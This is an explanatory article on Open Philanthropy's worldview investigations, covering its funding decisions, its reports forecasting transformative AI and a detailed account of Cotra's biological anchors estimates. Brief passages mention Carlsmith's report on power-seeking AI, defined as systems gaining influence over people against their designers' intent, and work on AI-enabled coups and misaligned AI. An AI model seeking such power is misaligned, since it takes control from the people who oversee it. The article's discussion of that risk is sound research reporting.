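# Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations: how a funder forecast AI to set its own priorities

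## The funder, its reports and the terms they use

Between 2020 and 2023, staff at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder based in San Francisco, published a series of long reports on the future of artificial intelligence. They tried to estimate when AI might transform the world, how fast that might happen, what it would do to economic growth and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The funder wanted the answers to help it decide how much money should go to reducing risks from AI and how much to its other causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. It called this research "worldview investigations". It used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving over others, and a worldview investigation was a long research project on one such belief. In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

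### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017.

Unlike many large foundations, which spend their own endowments, Open Philanthropy mostly worked out how Tuna and Moskovitz should spend their money. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes its role for Good Ventures as "outsourced foundation staff". The two donors have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and by the time of the renaming the organisation had helped them give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). With the change of name, the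 organisation also opened up to more donors by turning its former programme areas into funds they could join. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

According to its website, Coefficient Giving has made more than 6,000 grants since 2014, totalling over $8 billion. On 30 November 2026, Reid (2026) announced new money in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*. This brings the funder's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for the three years from 2026, all of it for global health. AI has been one cause among many from the start, so the funder needed a way to decide what share of its money AI should get.

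Open Philanthropy said in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that it had no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff and grantees often disagreed. A sentence such as "Open Philanthropy expects transformative AI by 2050" therefore attributes one researcher's estimate to the whole organisation. Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson wrote six of the seven main AI reports, and all three left Open Philanthropy in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and led it for many years, left in 2024.

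### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Most of the reports concern "transformative AI", a term that Karnofsky (2016) defined twice in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He chose the comparison by asking what the most significant developments in history had been and whether AI could match them. Open Philanthropy already treated reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year as extreme cases in its work on American policy, and Karnofsky meant something larger.

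Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if at least one of these descriptions fits:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
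- A technology that is itself built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky thought that anything fitting the detailed definition would quite likely fit the rough one, but neither strictly implies the other. The rough definition concerns what has happened to society, whereas the description about jobs concerns what AI could do. AI might be able to do most jobs at a competitive price before employers had reorganised anything around it. In that case, a forecaster using the jobs description would give an earlier year for transformative AI than one using the rough definition. People can confirm the descriptions about science and AI-based technology only once it is clear which technology drove the change.

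Cotra used a definition that is easier to check against economic statistics. According to Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on economic growth, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Her definition is also narrower than Karnofsky's, since AI surveillance might change political life as thoroughly as industry changed work while output grew at its usual pace.

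Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Karnofsky cites, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Both terms describe breadth of ability, while transformative AI describes size of effect. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be, for the most part, the less demanding term. An AGI would probably count as transformative, but AI could be transformative without being AGI. He gave the example of AI that analyses the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If such a system could not teach a class or negotiate a contract, it would not be AGI or superintelligence, but it would still be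 transformative.

The looser term directly affected the forecasts. Karnofsky wrote that his views on timing depended on there being many possible paths to transformative AI, not all of which require copying most of what a human brain does. Having more paths makes it more likely that at least one will lead to transformative AI early.

### Counting computation

Several of the reports base their arguments on how much computation an AI system needs. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) mainly uses FLOP/s, or operations per second. FLOP/s is a rate, like speed, while a number of FLOP is a total, like distance. Carlsmith uses FLOP/s both for chips and for a computer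 program that matches a brain. The computation needed to train a model is a total, so it is measured in FLOP.

According to his report, ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more. The report also gives figures for the V100, a chip that sold for roughly $10,000 in 2020 and can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A single V100 running at full speed would finish the training in 10¹⁹ / 10¹⁴ = 10⁵ seconds, or a little over a day.

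An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Training ResNet-152 took nine orders of magnitude more computation than using it once. Forecasters use orders of magnitude because their estimates are so uncertain that a factor of two makes little difference. Carlsmith, for example, found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, a range of four orders of magnitude.

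The number of operations is an incomplete measure because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer of them. The reports use "algorithmic progress" for the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. "Effective compute" is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with ten times as many FLOP as it used three years earlier, and the computation needed for a given result has halved each year. Each operation now achieves as much as eight did before, so effective compute has risen eightyfold. Multiplying the two is a simplification, since a new algorithm may save a great deal of computation in large models and little in small ones, but it lets forecasters put chips, budgets and algorithms on a single scale.

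### Dates, medians and probabilities

A forecast of when AI will arrive spreads probability over many years, but people usually quote only one or two figures from it. One is the probability that the AI in question will exist by a given date, such as 15% by 2036. Another is the median, or "median timeline", which is the year by which the forecaster thinks that probability reaches 50%.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra gave the results of her 2020 forecast as roughly a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds three more points from the same report: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 (the median before rounding) and almost 80% by 2100. Together, these points form a curve that rises by about one percentage point a year from 2031 to 2036, about two a year from then until the early 2050s,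 and well under one a year after that. The remaining probability, just over 20%, is that transformative AI comes after 2100 or never.

Cotra's median of 2050 meant that she thought transformative AI was as likely to arrive after 2050 as before it, not that she expected it in that year. A median also doesn't determine the rest of a forecast. Two people might both give 2050 while one puts the chance by 2036 at 5% and the other at 25%, and they would disagree sharply about how urgent the next few years are. An early probability doesn't determine the median either. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, which is consistent with a median of 2050 or 2150. He based the priority he gave to AI on that early probability and gave no median.

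The distinction also matters when scoring a forecast afterwards. If transformative AI arrived in 2031, that would not refute Cotra's 2020 curve, which gave about a one-in-ten chance of arrival by then. But the curve would score worse than one that had given a one-in-two chance.

### The seven reports

The earliest of the AI reports, Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), is the least like a forecast. It fitted a mathematical curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Carlsmith's study of the brain and Cotra's report on "biological anchors" followed within months. A biological anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the brain's computation, used to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Cotra released her report as a draft and, in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, called the particular estimates "very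 much in flux".

Davidson's "semi-informative priors" are starting estimates based on how long other research efforts have taken, without considering the technical details of AI. "Explosive growth" means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more. A power-seeking AI is a system that gains or keeps influence over people in ways its designers did not intend, and an existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

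| Author and date | Subject | Question | Headline answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, 2020 | Economic history | What does the long record of world output suggest about the future? | The fitted curve reaches infinity at a median year of 2047, which Roodman takes as a sign of instability |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Brain computation | How much computing power is enough to match the human brain? | More likely than not, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s; under 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ |
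| Cotra, 2020 | Biological anchors | When might someone be able to afford to train transformative AI? | About 15% by 2036; median about 2050 |
| Davidson, 2021 | Semi-informative priors | What chance of AGI does the history of research alone suggest? | About 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 |
| Davidson, 2021 | Explosive growth | Could AI make the economy grow about ten times faster? | Plausible by 2100 |
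| Carlsmith, 2021 | Power-seeking AI | How likely is an existential catastrophe from such AI by 2070? | About 5%, which Carlsmith raised to over 10% in 2022 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Takeoff speeds | How long from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them? | Median of about three years |

The answers are less comparable than they look in the table. Cotra's 15% and Davidson's 8% are both for 2036, but hers is for transformative AI and his is for AGI, which is mostly the harder standard to meet. His figure also leaves out nearly all the AI-specific information that hers includes. Roodman's 2047 is close to Cotra's median by coincidence. It is the year in which a curve fitted to past economic output becomes infinite, which Roodman calls impossible. He concluded from this result that the range of credible futures is wide.

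Some of the reports also rely on others. Cotra used Carlsmith's analysis of the brain, so a mistake in his numbers could affect her dates. Carlsmith acknowledged how uncertain those numbers were. His training is in philosophy, he found no consensus among neuroscientists, and he warned that the more than 30 experts he consulted may have favoured lower estimates of what the brain requires.

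## Why Open Philanthropy did its own research on AI

Open Philanthropy was dividing one pool of money between causes that have no common measure. How much AI risk should get depended partly on how soon transformative AI might arrive, so Open Philanthropy needed to forecast AI. Its staff profile of Davidson described his research on that question as "an input into how much capital" AI risk should get relative to other areas.

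### Dividing money between worldviews

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky illustrated the problem with malaria and hens. GiveWell estimated that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make companies give up eggs from caged hens spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, so $100 buys 10,000. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year is worth as much as a human's, and 100 times as much if a human's year is worth 100 times a hen's. But if hens don't suffer in a way that matters morally, the campaigns do no good. Better data on bed nets or egg companies would not settle how much a hen's year is worth.

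One response, which Karnofsky took seriously, is to pick the most convincing worldview and put all the money behind it. A charity doesn't go bankrupt when a bet fails, so it can aim for the most good on average and accept a high chance of achieving nothing. On that reasoning, it would still choose a worldview with a 1% chance of being right if that worldview's causes were 10,000 times better.

Karnofsky decided against putting all the money behind a single worldview, mainly because of diminishing returns. In causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, he guessed, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has $10 million and ten plausible worldviews. The first million does five units of good under the best worldview and one unit under each of the others. Putting all $10 million behind the best one yields 2 × 5 = 10 units, while putting $1 million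 behind each yields 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky called spreading money this way "worldview diversification". It also keeps staff working in several causes, so the funder can expand one quickly if its best guess changes.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument works only when the worldviews are roughly comparable in expected value. If the best one in the example were 50 times as good as the others, concentrating the money on it would yield 100 units and spreading the money only 59. He thought the plausible worldviews were close enough in expected value, though he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally.

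Diversification doesn't determine how much money each cause should get. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy proposed splitting its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. At least half would probably go to improving the long-term future, mostly by reducing the risk of global catastrophes, and about 10% to "straightforward charity" such as GiveWell's recommendations. Most of the rest was undecided. Staff would weigh how plausible they found each worldview and how good its giving opportunities were by that worldview's standards, and Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision.

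Under this scheme, the expected date of transformative AI affects the size of the long-term bucket. If such AI may arrive within a couple of decades, the present is an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, which is a reason to put more money in that bucket. A forecast also helps Open Philanthropy decide how to divide the bucket between AI and other risks, such as pandemics.

### The decision of 2016

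Open Philanthropy made AI a priority before it could publish a detailed forecast. Its 2015 report on the cause was a "shallow investigation", a brief look at whether an area deserved more research. Open Philanthropy called the timing of advanced AI "highly uncertain" in the report. It had talked to researchers, and it cited surveys in which many AI researchers saw a substantial probability that machines would be able to do most human professions within 10 to 40 years. It gave no probability of its own, but argued that a plausible risk with such high stakes was worth preparing for.

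In May 2016, Karnofsky estimated that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. By this he meant that he was fairly confident a maximally thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident it would produce at least 1%. If he had not believed this, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority.

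Karnofsky chose 20 years because supporting new organisations and fields of research can take decades to produce results. In the post announcing the priority, Open Philanthropy therefore treated a 20-year window as "urgent" for a philanthropist. An early date also made technical research look more useful. Karnofsky had previously thought that safety research done in 2016 would probably be irrelevant by the time transformative AI arrived, because the methods of building AI would have changed too much. That objection is weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years.

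He had looked for support in surveys and trends, and found little in either. In the survey he considered most useful, from 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked leading AI researchers by what year there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034, both within his 20 years. But he believed the respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. Their dates might be too early, because people who take part in such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late, because they may have projected past progress forward without allowing for the money and researchers then entering the field. So he couldn't correct the answers simply by shifting them.

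The most relevant work on trends was about when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Karnofsky took it to mean that they might already have done so and, if not, had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. He thought this revealed very little about what AI would be able to do, because a fast enough computer would still need the right program.

Karnofsky's estimate therefore rested mostly on long conversations with three technical advisers, who were also his friends. Together with three other early-career researchers, they listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that humans manage and that AI researchers had not yet reproduced. It was not clear that the list was very long, or that any of the problems required decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain. Extensions of existing methods might solve many of them. Karnofsky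 wrote that a longer and more varied list could have led him to a much lower probability. By comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, because he could identify several hard steps, some of them slowed by lengthy experiments and regulation.

This method gave outsiders very little to check. The conversations were undocumented, the group had not decided whether to publish its list, and Karnofsky said he could not realistically hope to be very convincing. Open Philanthropy still acted on the estimate. At first this mainly meant prioritizing AI in how senior staff spent their time, but large grants soon followed. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million for AI risk in 2017, as much as for criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare combined.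 The AI company OpenAI received $30 million of that.

### What research could still change

Karnofsky made AI a priority four years before the first of the AI reports appeared, so the reports cannot have been the original reason for it, but they could still have led Open Philanthropy to lower it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered the possibility that transformative AI had a negligible chance of arriving within 20 years. AI would then have lost its special standing but remained one of the funder's causes. It is less clear how the funder would have responded to an estimate of, say, 3%.

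The reports could also affect how much money AI eventually received, because Open Philanthropy had not yet decided how to spend most of its donors' wealth. In early 2018 it thought its giving might not peak for ten years or more. That year it chose to hold money in reserve and not expand its budgets until it was more confident about its priorities.

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was still working to refine its view of AI timelines, partly by surveying research on forecasting. In *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the organisation, listed subjects on which it wanted more research, including how to compare causes, how to act under different kinds of uncertainty and which beings deserve moral concern. He mentioned the timing of AI only to illustrate one kind of uncertainty. He gave the same figure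 as Karnofsky and said he didn't know what else he could do to narrow the range much further.

Two years later the organisation assigned staff to that very problem. Karnofsky (2019), in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, announced a new "worldview investigations" function with three aims:

- to identify debatable views that play a key role in the choice of causes;
- to examine the arguments for and against them in depth;
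- to set those arguments out in a form that outsiders could understand and criticise.

Karnofsky's example of such a view was that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036, which restated his own 2016 claim with a specific year. Cotra and Davidson later gave probabilities for the same year. Karnofsky wrote that he would consider it a major benefit if the work changed the minds of the staff or of people who disagreed with them.

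Carlsmith joined the team at the start of 2019 and eventually led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith recalled that the team's early summary of the hypotheses it was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", referring to timelines, the speed of takeoff, economic growth and catastrophic risk. The team wanted to make its case clear enough that a thoughtful person who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers could follow it, and then either accept it or explain where it went wrong. Its model was GiveWell's public analysis of malaria nets, which most donors never read closely but anyone can spot-check. Outsiders could not check Karnofsky's 2016 estimate in this way, because so much of it depended on private conversations.

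### Why it couldn't buy the answers

Under the 2019 plan, contractors or grantees might write some of the reports. But a year earlier, Open Philanthropy had considered paying for outside research on the merits of different worldviews and expected to find few opportunities. Karnofsky had also thought of convening leading AI researchers for a long, structured forecasting exercise. He doubted they would take part, since the work was slow, speculative, and unlikely to advance anyone's career, and he thought assembling such a group might take years.

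The questions also did not belong to any one discipline. Comparing a brain with a computer requires neuroscience and computer engineering, while forecasting the effect of AI on growth requires economics and some view of what AI will be able to do. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that most of the questions drew on several fields without matching the focus and methods of any of them. An analyst therefore had to learn several large bodies of research, knowing they would never be a true expert in any. They also had to spend a lot of time getting feedback from specialists and keep deciding which sub-questions needed thorough study and which needed only a quick look.

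Open Philanthropy found it hard to recruit for this work. It spent most of 2018 searching for research analysts and hired five. The long trial periods were harder to run than it had hoped, and it decided not to repeat them on that scale. The following year, the worldview investigations team gained one person, Davidson, and Karnofsky still called it "a very hard area to hire for". Davidson had a master's degree in physics and philosophy and had worked as a science teacher and a data scientist. Cotra had studied electrical engineering and computer science, and in 2017 she had written Open Philanthropy's report on whether hens are better off in cage-free systems.

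Karnofsky said in the same review that the work had been "significantly more challenging than expected". The team had begun with several questions about AI risk, but once it saw how long each would take, it focused only on whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. It had three drafts in progress. The closest thing to a finished, public worldview investigation was Muehlhauser's 2017 report on which beings deserve moral concern.

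A year later, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed the first four AI reports as public. The team then turned to the dangers of transformative AI and to questions for the funder's global health work, such as what dollar value to put on a year of healthy life. Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* added Davidson's report on explosive growth and Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI. By narrowing its work to timelines, the team had put the question of how soon transformative AI would come ahead of how dangerous it would be, although the case for prioritizing AI risk depended on both. Carlsmith's estimate of the danger came out five years after Open Philanthropy decided to make AI risk a priority.

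### From a team to outside groups

By 2022 an outside organisation was doing some of the research that Open Philanthropy had previously needed to do itself. Epoch, now called Epoch AI, studies trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy reports that it recommended $1.96 million for Epoch's general support in June 2022, then $188,558 specifically for its "worldview investigations" related to AI, and then another $6.9 million for general support in 2023. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records a further $4.1 million over two years. The four grants total about $13.2 million, of which less than 2% was earmarked for worldview investigations.

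The funder's own team continued alongside Epoch until 2025, when its members moved on. Davidson left early in the year. Lukas Finnveden, who had worked on AI-enabled coups and on making deals with misaligned AI, moved to the AI safety group Redwood Research in the summer, and Carlsmith left in the autumn. The fullest public account of the team's end is a reply to the user Ozzie on the Effective Altruism Forum, written by the last head of a separate team at the funder that had worked on priorities among global catastrophic risks. Management had closed that separate team because it did not seem on track to answer the most important strategic questions, while the worldview investigations team wound down because its members took other jobs. The funder's work on catastrophic risks was left with little capacity for pure research, although the same person noted that making grants in this area involves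 a good deal of research.

Cotra moved into grantmaking before she left, and led the funder's technical AI safety programme in 2024. She now assesses the risk of humans losing control of advanced AI at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution that sets out how its model Claude should behave, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists a September 2026 article on whether a shortage of data would prevent an intelligence explosion, so he is still working on the speed of takeoff. He also sits on the board of Epoch, according to his website.

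## Estimating the computation needed to train transformative AI

Cotra's biological anchors method forecasts when transformative AI will arrive by first estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. It then estimates when a developer could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra based the first estimate on a comparison with the human brain.

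Earlier forecasters, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had focused on when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power. Karnofsky objected to such comparisons in 2016 on the grounds that a fast computer still needs the right program. Cotra's focus on training partly answers this objection. In machine learning, as Carlsmith pointed out, training produces the program, so a forecast based on the computation needed for training accounts for at least part of the difficulty of creating it.

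### The computing power of a brain

Carlsmith wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. In a summary of his work, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he compared this to planning a brick bridge when only one bridge exists. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. In the same way, studying the brain can show how many FLOP/s are enough, but not the minimum needed.

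Carlsmith tried four methods and put most weight on the "mechanistic" one, which estimates the computation needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumed that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to model whether it fires, which gives the same range for the brain's 10¹¹ neurons.

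Carlsmith guessed that this budget is also enough for learning, partly because many of the changes involved are slower than the signals themselves, but he counted learning among the method's largest uncertainties. He expected other kinds of signalling, such as molecules that drift between cells, to add little because they are slower, less precise or rarer. However, a very detailed neural-network model of how neurons behave could imply a much higher figure, about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

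The "functional" method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already approximate, and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec had estimated that 10⁹ calculations a second could do the work of the retina. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so his figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. But he assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, when it does much more. Scaling up from newer neural-network models of the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith also compared the visual cortex with a program that classifies images, and got estimates of up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. These rest on guesses, which he called "very made-up", about how much of the cortex's capacity goes to that task.

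The "limit" method uses physics to estimate an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary FLOP erase bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The brain might avoid this limit by computing in ways that erase fewer bits. Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident of this.

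The "communication" method compares how fast information moves around a brain and around a computer. AI Impacts, a research group, used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison that suggested 10¹⁴ or less. Carlsmith had not vetted either figure. Like the mechanistic estimate, the AI Impacts estimate starts from the number of signals reaching synapses, so the two are not independent.

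Carlsmith's conclusion that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough therefore rests mainly on the mechanistic method. He was more convinced by the arguments that less than 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough than by the arguments that more was necessary. He added that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary.

### From running a model to training it

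To get from the computation a brain performs to the computation that training would take, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a formula. With her central values for the rate at which training data grows, it is:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

- F is the computation the model performs in one "subjective second".
- H is the horizon length, in subjective seconds.
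- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets.
- 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of training examples the model needs.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For a language model, that is the time needed to process three or four words, according to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report. This unit allows comparison between machines that run at different speeds. A model that performs 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also reads 1,000 times as fast does the same amount of computation per subjective second as the brain.

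Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected the designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's. She then estimated the number of parameters from existing networks. Each parameter typically accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP each time a network processes an input. She thought a model would have to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second to keep pace with a person. This range roughly covers the firing rate of synapses, the speed of speech and human reaction times. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP a second. She chose about 30, towards the upper end, because developers would want to keep the number of parameters down. Dividing 10¹⁶ by 30 gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

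Cotra estimated from theory and experiments with existing models that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many training examples, so the formula raises the number of parameters, P, to the power of 0.8. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or roughly two per parameter.

If each example takes only one subjective second, the model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, about 20 million years at human speed. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, training takes 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or close to 10³¹. This is about 65 million times the computation used in the largest training run of 2019, which trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

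Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis covers examples lasting 1 to 1,000 seconds, and she gave its median as about 10³¹ FLOP. The formula gives 2 × 10³² FLOP for the geometric midpoint of that range, about 32 seconds, and Epoch AI's guide gives about 10³² for the short horizon. Part of the difference may arise because Cotra combined whole probability distributions, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the central values. A factor of ten or twenty is small compared with the uncertainty about horizon length.

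### How long a task must run before it teaches anything

Horizon length is how long a model must work, in subjective time, before it gets a useful training signal. It is very short for a model trained to predict the next word, which gets a signal after every word, but could be years for a model trained to write novels and graded only on the finished book. Training computation is proportional to horizon length, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more computation. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

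Cotra's case for long horizons begins with the observation that people need much less practice than machines. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, processed text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Cotra thought that to transform the economy, a model would have to learn unfamiliar jobs or fields of research about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training algorithm doesn't learn that efficiently, so developers would probably have to use it to produce a model that has its own, better way of learning, an approach known as meta-learning. Evolution gave animals this ability by selecting among them over generations that lasted months or years. Telling which of two models learns better might take a similar length of subjective time.

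Cotra tested this idea on video games. In 2020 no model could pick up an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model with about 3 × 10⁹ parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. Her formula then gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had trained such a model. The failure is consistent with her theory, but it would also have occurred if the methods of 2020 could not produce this ability with any amount of computation.

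She also gave several reasons why horizons might be much shorter. Human raters can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A long chain of reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn separately. Skills can also transfer. A game of Dota, another video game, lasts around 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to beat people at it with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy.

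If a transformative task combines short and long skills, the average, or effective horizon, depends heavily on the mix. Cotra considered a simple case in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, but 4.4 years, more than 100,000 times longer, if it is 20%. She wrote that different intuitions about this question seemed to be an important reason why people disagreed about timelines.

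### Six hypotheses and a remainder

Cotra divided her probability among six hypotheses about how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms, and kept some back in case all six were too low. The hypotheses covered several horizons and more than one comparison with biology.

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
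| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
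| Evolution | Training resembles the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than the evolution hypothesis predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime hypothesis starts from the computation a brain performs in about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times as much as AlphaStar's training took. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, because existing models needed far more data than people do and because babies may be born with useful knowledge that a model would have to learn. She then ruled out amounts below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷. If so little were enough, she reasoned, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least earned a great deal from a weaker one. The adjustment raised the median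 from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, and the same argument was one reason she gave the hypothesis so little weight.

To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, Cotra multiplied the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first nervous systems by 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the combined computation of all the animals alive at a typical moment. This gave 10⁴¹ FLOP. She based that rate on nematodes, tiny worms, assuming 10²¹ of them at 10,000 FLOP/s each. She thought engineers could do better than evolution, for example with smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. But she did not lower the estimate, partly because she might have undercounted by omitting things such as the precursors of neurons.

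The genome hypothesis starts from the idea that evolution searched through genomes rather than through every possible brain. A genome holds only about 750 megabytes and contains the instructions for growing a brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, since each parameter would have to perform millions of FLOP at a time instead of 1 to 100. The video-game test also counted against the hypothesis. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so if genome size determined the cost of training, a model that learned new games quickly would have cost less than $3 million to train, and somebody should have trained one by 2020. She still gave the hypothesis 10% of the weight, mostly because the genome might indicate how much long-horizon training an ordinary network needs.

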